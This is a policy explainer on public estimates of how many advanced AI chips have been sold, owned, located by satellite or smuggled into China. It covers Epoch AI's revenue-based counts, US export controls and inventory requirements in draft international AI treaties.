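# How many advanced AI chips have been shipped, and how many are untracked or smuggled: the public estimates

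## What an inventory of AI chips would have to count

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the best-known example, and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is another. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running together for months. Several proposals for international limits on AI focus on the chips because a government can hide code or data far more easily than a building full of hardware.

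No treaty of this kind exists. If states signed one, inspectors would start from the installed base, meaning all the AI chips sold so far that still work. No public register lists those chips, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Their draft therefore counts computing power, and it covers any hardware that could train or run AI models once enough of that hardware is housed together. Public estimates are narrower. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that follows computing trends, covers dedicated AI chips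 from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

### From the designer to the data center

Most of these companies design chips and have others manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors that go into AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced plants need, and two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. After packaging and testing, firms such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo build the chips into servers, often with eight H100s in each. The servers then go to the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), smaller cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments, sometimes through distributors and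 brokers. Cloud companies rent out their chips, so the user of a chip is often not its owner.

Counting is easiest at the top of this chain. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) found that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometer scale or finer, and thought monitoring their total output would be relatively straightforward. Further down the chain, the records are scattered. A treaty authority could reconstruct much of the sales history from the records of chip designers and server makers, and check those records against what owners declare. Resales are harder to trace, and China's growing domestic chip industry keeps separate records.

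### Why old chips would matter to a treaty

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden clusters (sets of chips working together or under one controller). A state that wants to cheat will try to get past the weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check will detect it. Without a starting inventory, the weakest check would probably be the search for hidden clusters.

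Shavit's proposal for inspecting chips depends on a complete list of them, because inspectors can never draw a chip that is missing from it. Each chip would occasionally log the model it was training, and inspectors would read the logs of chips drawn at random from an owner's stock. If a share *q* of the stock took part in a forbidden training run and inspectors draw *s* chips, their probability of missing the run is roughly (1 − *q*)^*s*. A run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, would occupy about 990 H100s for 30 days. In a stock of 100,000 chips that is about 1%, and inspectors would need some 2,980 draws a year for a 90% chance of catching every such run. In a stock of 10 million they would need about 299,000.

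Chips already sold may soon matter less to an inventory because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI notes that even if chips never wore out, most of the world's AI computing power would come from chips shipped in the past two years. Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many chips already sold, but expected those chips to become less important. Scher and colleagues respond that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

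### Chips and H100-equivalents

A bare count of chips misleads, because one chip can do many times the work of another. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second and divides it by the figure for one H100. ("8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation, and "dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros.)

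A count of chips can misrepresent computing power because chip models differ in performance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, counts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, as 126 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.315 each. At that rate, 1,000 A100s equal 315 H100e. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so 1,000 TPUv7s equal about 2,300 H100e. A state that owned both lots and declared only the A100s would have declared half of its chips but 12% of its computing power.

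The unit measures a chip's rated performance and ignores memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. It runs trained models better, but the unit counts the two chips as equal.

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent slightly differently, as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so one H100-equivalent is 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. For most chips the two definitions give nearly the same ratio, because halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed.

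### Sold, operating, owned, placed, smuggled

Two estimates can disagree because they count chips in different states. A chip is *sold* once the designer has delivered it. It is *operating* once it runs in a data center, which may be months later. Epoch AI tries to count all delivered chips, including those not yet online and those since retired, so its totals are somewhat higher than the number operating at any given time. A chip's *owner is publicly known* if filings, company statements or press reports tie it to a particular company. Its *site is publicly known* only if a public source places it in a particular facility. This is a much harder test to meet, because a company may disclose how many chips it has bought but not where they are. A chip is *smuggled* if someone has physically moved it into China in breach of US export controls. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia is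 not smuggling them, though other rules may apply.

These states overlap, since a smuggled chip has also been sold and is very likely operating. A chip missing from public data may still be in the seller's records, along with its invoice, serial number and delivery address.

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia could therefore locate most of the chips at a time when the public could locate few or none. Nvidia did not find the other 50,000 or so, but that alone does not show that they went to China.

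The *unlocated stock* consists of chips that no public source places at a particular site. The *unverified stock* consists of chips for which treaty inspectors could not confirm existence, location and owner, even with access to records and buildings. The unlocated stock is bound to be much larger, because it includes the chips in every data center whose operator publishes nothing. Smuggled chips are a separate quantity, and inspectors might find many of them in ordinary Chinese data centers if China cooperated.

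### US export controls since 2022

Whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on the law on the day it arrived, and the law has changed often. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, restricted advanced chips above certain technical limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* tightened and widened the restrictions.

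Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits. By April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to sell the chip to China, Chinese buyers had bought almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI estimates at about 220,000 H100e. In July 2025 the US government agreed to approve sales, but Chinese regulators then blocked imports.

In December 2025, news broke that Washington would also allow exports of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20 by IFP's measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January. Officials now review license applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half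 of what its maker ships to US customers. The policy change does not show how many chips went to China, if any.

The latest change to the export controls covers chips that never enter China. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, at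 one data center or across linked ones. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which a chip leaves its declared buyer or destination. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports. These requirements may be the most useful part of the rule for an inventory, since the US government will learn from the licenses and reports where many chips in those five countries are supposed to be, even if the public never sees them.

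### What states would have to declare

Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would have a permanent ID. An international directory would link that ID to an owner and record every resale, with an exemption for the small fraction of chips that individuals buy. The proposal would limit the size of training runs and leave governments to set the limit.

Baker and colleagues start with large clusters. They call a cluster large when its total computing power matches that of thousands of high-end chips. The hardware can be spread over many places, as long as one entity controls it. They add that in practice the threshold could be far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. Owners would declare the clusters they hold, and users would declare what they run on them, through technology that protects their secrets. A registry of individual chips would help but is not essential.

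The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It covers any set of chips above 16 H100e that share a site, a fast connection or a workload. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough, as are seven TPUv7s. Counting operations alone, it would take 51 A100s to exceed the threshold, but the draft also sets a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, which 17 of the 80-gigabyte A100s exceed. Each state would have to submit a register of its covered chips within 120 days of the treaty's start and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. Broken chips would stay on it until inspectors certified their destruction.

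The figure of 16 comes from the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below the scale of leading models in 2025. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need two years to get there. The draft's appendix works out the same sum for larger clusters and adds a timetable for registering them:

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
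|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | may become quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | likely to be challenging |

The last row of the timetable allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100e, but the treaty's articles give states only 120 days to find every covered cluster. The two-year schedule seems a more realistic guide to what inspectors could achieve.

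The lower the limit, the more complete the inventory has to be. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of roughly 20 million. If a register missed 1% of that stock, 200,000 H100e would be unaccounted for. Under a limit of 16, those chips could fill almost 12,000 illegal clusters of 17, each small enough for an office. Under a limit of 100,000, they could form at most two illegal clusters, and each would need power lines visible to satellites if it were housed at one site. If the missing chips belonged to hundreds of unrelated owners, there would be no illegal clusters to find under the higher limit. But the higher limit would also allow clusters large enough to break the draft's training ban. According to the table, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e could do so in 12 days.

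The proposed limits would also diverge over time. Baker and colleagues tie "large" to the high-end chips of the day, so their limit rises with the industry and old chips gradually fall below it. They accept that a fixed amount of computing power will probably become impossible to police, and want inspectors to watch the leading edge while others prepare defenses. Scher and colleagues want to hold AI capabilities where they are, but better algorithms let the same chips achieve more. By their figure, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Unless the treaty's restrictions on research stopped that trend, a limit of 16 H100e would have to shrink to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

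## Counts from company accounts: how many chips have been sold

Nvidia and most of its rivals do not publish how many AI chips they sell each quarter. Nvidia does publish its revenue, and dividing that by the approximate price of a chip gives an estimate of the number sold. Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia and relies on less direct evidence for most other chip designers.

### From revenue to chips

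Nvidia splits its data center revenue into computing and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). In recent years computing has made up 80 to 85%. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of computing revenue, and software and cloud services for the rest. It divides the hardware revenue among chip models based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each quarter. To estimate how many of each model were sold, it then divides that model's revenue by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts' figures. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so Epoch AI finally spreads the results over calendar quarters.

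The quarter from February to April 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia gave unusually full details. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the weaker chip for China, which was about 13% of computing revenue. Total computing revenue was therefore about $35 billion. Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100, brought in nearly 70%. That leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200, which belong to the earlier Hopper generation. With prices from the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, and ignoring the few percent for software, the sum runs as follows:

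| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 660,000 | 1,660,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $35 billion | | 1,290,000 | 1,950,000 |

The H20 made up 31% of the chips but only 3% of the computing power. H20 buyers paid about five times as much per H100-equivalent as Blackwell buyers did.

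Price is the weakest input. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for this type of Blackwell chip, so Nvidia may have sold between 580,000 and 740,000 of them that quarter. The difference equals about 400,000 H100e. Nvidia also sells some chips individually and others inside complete servers, which bring in more money per chip, and outsiders can only guess the proportions.

### Nvidia's own count

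According to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in a speech in Washington in October 2025 that Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. He said Hopper had reached 4 million GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's term for its AI chips) over "its entire life".

Huang added that each Blackwell has two GPUs in one large package. From the speech alone, it is unclear whether the 6 million were packages or dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Small print on the slide, which Epoch AI quotes, gives two GPUs per chip, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips, counting each package as one chip, as is usual. Nvidia's revenue also supports the lower count. All its computing revenue from February to October 2025, plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the quarter before, comes to $122 billion. If Nvidia had shipped 6 million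 packages, they would have sold for an average of at most about $20,000 each, well below the reported prices.

Both figures leave out China. Huang first excluded "China and Asia", then described the figures as "just the West", and finally said "we're excluding China". Epoch AI takes this to mean China alone.

Epoch AI's own method gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells up to the same month. The Hopper figure is close, but the Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, a gap of 460,000 chips or nearly 1.2 million H100e. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, but it does not necessarily mean that any chips are missing. Epoch AI may have assumed Blackwell prices that were too high or counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, and it has not tried to fully resolve the discrepancy. An authority with access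 to Nvidia's sales records could do so immediately.

A treaty would still have to define what counts as one chip. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that Nvidia was planning a next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL144, with 144 GPUs. Nvidia now sells the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL72. A register that mixed the two ways of counting could be wrong by a factor of two.

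### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. Epoch AI attributes about $13 billion of that to custom AI chips, including about $12 billion from Google. No price list exists, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The price is the production cost divided by (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of the price that Broadcom keeps as gross profit. Epoch AI considers any *m* from 50% to 65% plausible. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at 50%, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%.

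AMD reports combined revenue for its AI chips and ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI has to estimate their share of revenue for most quarters.

Amazon builds its Trainium chips for its own data centers, so there are no sales to count. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch AI estimated that two large campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It guessed that this was half of the total, which gave an estimate of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million, well below that range. The estimate was too high because the campuses held far more than half of the chips. Correcting it lowered the world total by about 740,000 H100e.

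The next table adds up the quarterly rows in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, but uses Amazon's figure for Trainium2 in place of the old one. The rows begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other companies, and most end in autumn 2025.

| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | reported computing revenue, checked against shipment figures |
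| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 1.4 | 0.9 | one company statement |
| Huawei | 1.3 | 0.7 | outside analysts |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | estimated share of data center revenue |

Together these come to about 18.6 million chips, with 17 million H100e of computing power. Nvidia's chips provide two thirds of that computing power, so the best evidence covers the largest part of the total.

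### Why the ranges are so wide

Where it can, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval, a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It calculates the interval with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the resulting number of chips. Epoch AI says the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom.

Small errors can produce a range that wide because the method multiplies and divides uncertain numbers. For example, a chip's share of revenue and its price might each be wrong by a factor of 1.3 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the count could be wrong by a factor of about 1.45 in either direction, making the top of the range 2.1 times the bottom.

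The intervals are much wider for some chips than for others. Epoch AI gives 444,000 to 609,000 for Nvidia's B200 in the first quarter of 2025, so the high end is about 1.4 times the low end. For Google's new TPUv7 in the third quarter, it gives 24,000 to 78,000, a ratio of more than three. Adding up many quarters cancels some of the error, but if the assumed price is too high in every quarter, every count will be too low. The intervals also depend on the model behind them being right, and the model for Trainium2 was wrong.

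### Legal sales to China and Huawei's output

Nvidia made three main models for China under successive versions of the US export rules. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 rules stopped those sales, and then about 1.5 million H20s. These 1.7 million chips amount to only about 380,000 H100e, including 220,000 from the H20s. All of these were ordinary sales, so Nvidia's records should show the first buyers.

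The number of H200s that have followed since Washington began considering licenses for them is harder to establish. IFP reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 for China before it reportedly moved the production capacity to Rubin chips. If Nvidia had delivered them all, they would have added more computing power than all the H20s combined. Deliveries do not seem imminent, since Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center computing in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

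China's largest domestic supplier is Huawei, whose main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the newer, more powerful 910C. Huawei's accounts play no part in the estimate. Epoch AI combines figures from outside analysts, who disagree widely about 2025:

- The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs.
- Bernstein, a brokerage, expected 350,000 of each.
- Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs.
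- The US Commerce Department gave 200,000 Ascends in total.

Epoch AI settles on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the other sources. That comes to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval looks too narrow given how much the sources disagree, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's unit counts too literally. For 2024, it estimates 180,000 H100e.

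The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, and if its figure and Epoch AI's are both right, about three quarters of the Ascends made in 2025 contained imported parts. Huawei imported dies from TSMC, along with high-bandwidth memory, until the US tightened the relevant export controls. Ascends with imported parts count as Huawei's output rather than as smuggled chips, because the dies entered China as components. Inspectors could compare TSMC's records of those dies with the number of Ascends Huawei declared, at least for the years when the imports continued.

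According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated performance, though real performance may differ. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is far smaller but publishes how many chips it sells. It sold 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,000 of these were small chips for use outside data centers. The other 110,000 are equivalent to only about 29,000 H100e.

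### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI does not count Meta's MTIA chips, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi or the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta says it has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel once expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications, and probably fell short. Epoch AI thinks these uncounted chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it admits its research on them is fairly shallow. At the end of 2025, 10% would have been about 2 million H100e.

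The counts also exclude gaming chips, Nvidia's lower-grade L40 data center chips, and anything Nvidia sold before 2022. These omissions don't change the world total much. They could matter more under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is not limited to dedicated AI chips.

The counts also include chips that no longer work. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, though the true lifespan is disputed. Dead chips have little effect on the total computing power. Even if owners had scrapped every Nvidia and Google chip they bought before 2024, the loss would be only about 1.6 million H100e. But inspectors would still have to account for each of those 3.2 million chips. A state could hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, so the draft treaty's demand for certified destruction makes sense even for old hardware.

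### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's quarterly data imply that Nvidia had sold about 4.7 million H100e by the end of 2024. If installation takes about three months, roughly 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips were operating in early 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first combined figure for several designers, putting the total for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's accounts at that time ran only to late October 2025.

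By May 2026, the estimate for chips sold up to the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), perhaps 16 million of that was operating if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, well before they reach a data center. Several million H100e may therefore be in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centers at any moment, and inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss them.

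Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Multiplying the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. About 60% of this stock was less than a year old, so most of the sales records a treaty authority needed would be recent.

Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The similar 2.6-fold figure measures growth in the total stock. If sales stayed at 6 million H100e a quarter, their growth rate would drop to zero, but a stock of 31 million would still reach 55 million within a year. An older Epoch AI estimate, a doubling every seven months, also describes quarterly sales. It shows faster growth because it included 2023, when sales rose about sixfold.

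If quarterly sales kept to the nine-month trend after June, the total passed 38 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Google's share of that quarter's sales is already known. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100e, twice as much computing power as in the quarter before. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for August to October, up 110% from a year earlier. Estimating the number of chips from that revenue will be harder than before, because the first Rubin systems have reached customers and Epoch AI must now also estimate their price and share of sales.

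## Ownership records and satellite images: how many chips can be placed

Sales figures give the total number of chips but not their owners or locations, and the owners are easier to identify than the locations.

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia does not publish a list of customers, but it regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest ones. For most of 2025, "large cloud providers" accounted for about half. Epoch AI takes that term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026, those four and Meta accounted for slightly over half.

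To divide this total among the companies, Epoch AI starts with a rounded average of financial analysts' estimates, in which Meta accounted for 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centers accounted for about 88% of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought nothing else from Nvidia, so Meta's share of data center sales was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which seems unlikely because AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13% for 2025.

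Hyperscalers also pay 5 to 10% less than other buyers for the same servers. If their share of the market is *h* and their discount is *d*, they receive (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If they make up half the market, that is 1.03 to 1.06 times as many.

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign to an owner, because Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's. This is why the five hyperscalers own around 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips but 71% of the total. The rule will not work for 2026, because the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself.

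CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that specializes in AI), has disclosed enough data to estimate its GPU count directly. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and the network. For 2025 it disclosed only the power capacity. Epoch AI divided the increase by the power that each generation of chip needs and added chips awaiting installation, to get a total of about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, at the end of the year. Epoch estimates that the GPUs in service should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

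The table applies these results to a world total of 20 million H100e. The 71% share comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, and the figures for Google and China come from Epoch AI's announcement of the data.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 | 46% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.0 | 5% |
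| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Other | 3.4 | 17% |

### What "Other" contains

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Most of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI also lists research organizations such as the US national laboratories, and companies that prefer to own their chips. Many of the buyers are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US support but companies mostly own. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main markets.

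The "Other" category is not a count of hidden chips. Epoch AI's charts include Tesla there for simplicity, although Tesla has told investors that it has 120,000 H100e. Nvidia or a server maker should have a record of nearly every first buyer in the category.

Smuggled chips are probably in "Other" too, since Epoch AI assumes they passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies rather than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If its median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled is right, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the category.

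A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is well known. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include even the country a chip is in, and US hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

### From cooling fans to chips

The search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through satellite images of the area and recognized buildings like those Amazon had built in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

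Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips can use. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then lead from the image to the chips:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
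- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The estimate can be checked against a permit for the building, which lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the listed flow would remove 211.7 megawatts.

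The permit does not list the chips, so estimating their number requires assumptions. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power would be about 191 megawatts. A TPUv7 uses up to 960 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to include the server and network, giving 1,670 watts per chip. If Google had filled the building with TPUv7s, it would hold about 115,000 of them, or roughly 260,000 H100e. If Google had used H100s instead, at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts each, the building would hold 130,000 chips and have half as much computing power.

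The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data, which makes this a weaker test. Its further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

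### What the satellite database covers

Epoch AI has described 99 AI data centers this way, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that they held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because both the sites' computing power and the world total are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the share was 44% in September, with 86 sites. The 13 additional sites raised it by only two points, presumably because the world total was also growing.

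If the roughly 38 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026 were all running by early December, the database locates about 17.5 million of them and leaves 20.5 million unlocated. At the ends of the interval, the unlocated stock would be 8 million or 27 million. Any chips in warehouses would add to the unlocated total.

Many of the missing chips are probably in data centers below 100 megawatts, which get little press coverage and which Epoch AI has mostly passed over in favor of larger ones. A 50-megawatt site could hold over 30,000 H100s, far above the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Epoch's database also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

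### China and the Horinger site

Coverage of China is thin. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports 62 computing centers in Horinger New Area, a district of nearby Hohhot. Some of these sites may be small or unfinished, but together they outnumber all the sites in Epoch AI's database.

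Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows Huawei's campus in Horinger, China, building by building from October 2023, when workers began clearing land in three zones. One zone never got enough cooling for AI. In a June 2025 satellite image, colored smears showed that the fans on the first AI building's cooling towers were moving, so the building was running. By March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but no water vapor rose from them and a crane still stood overhead. Epoch AI did not count that building until May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. After a third building opened in August, the estimate reached 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e, about 5.5% of the computing power at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center.

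The images don't show how full the buildings are. Epoch AI reduces its figures for Horinger to match the share of server racks reportedly occupied in the district, about 76%. It also has to infer the chips, in this case Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. How much depends on that inference is clear from two other Chinese sites, in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), set here beside an American one:

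| Site | IT power (MW) | Chips assumed | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Huawei 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power. If Alibaba had 910Cs in Zhangbei instead of H20s, the site's 169 megawatts would power about 94,000 H100e, three times the published estimate. Smuggled Blackwells would raise the figure further, and the rooftop fans would look the same. Inspectors can therefore use satellite images to choose which buildings to visit, but they need records or a visit to identify the chips.

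### Megaspeed: an inventory check that failed

The cloud company Megaspeed provides the best public example of an attempt to match chips in records with chips in data centers. It imported 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by the Thai news site Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwells. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

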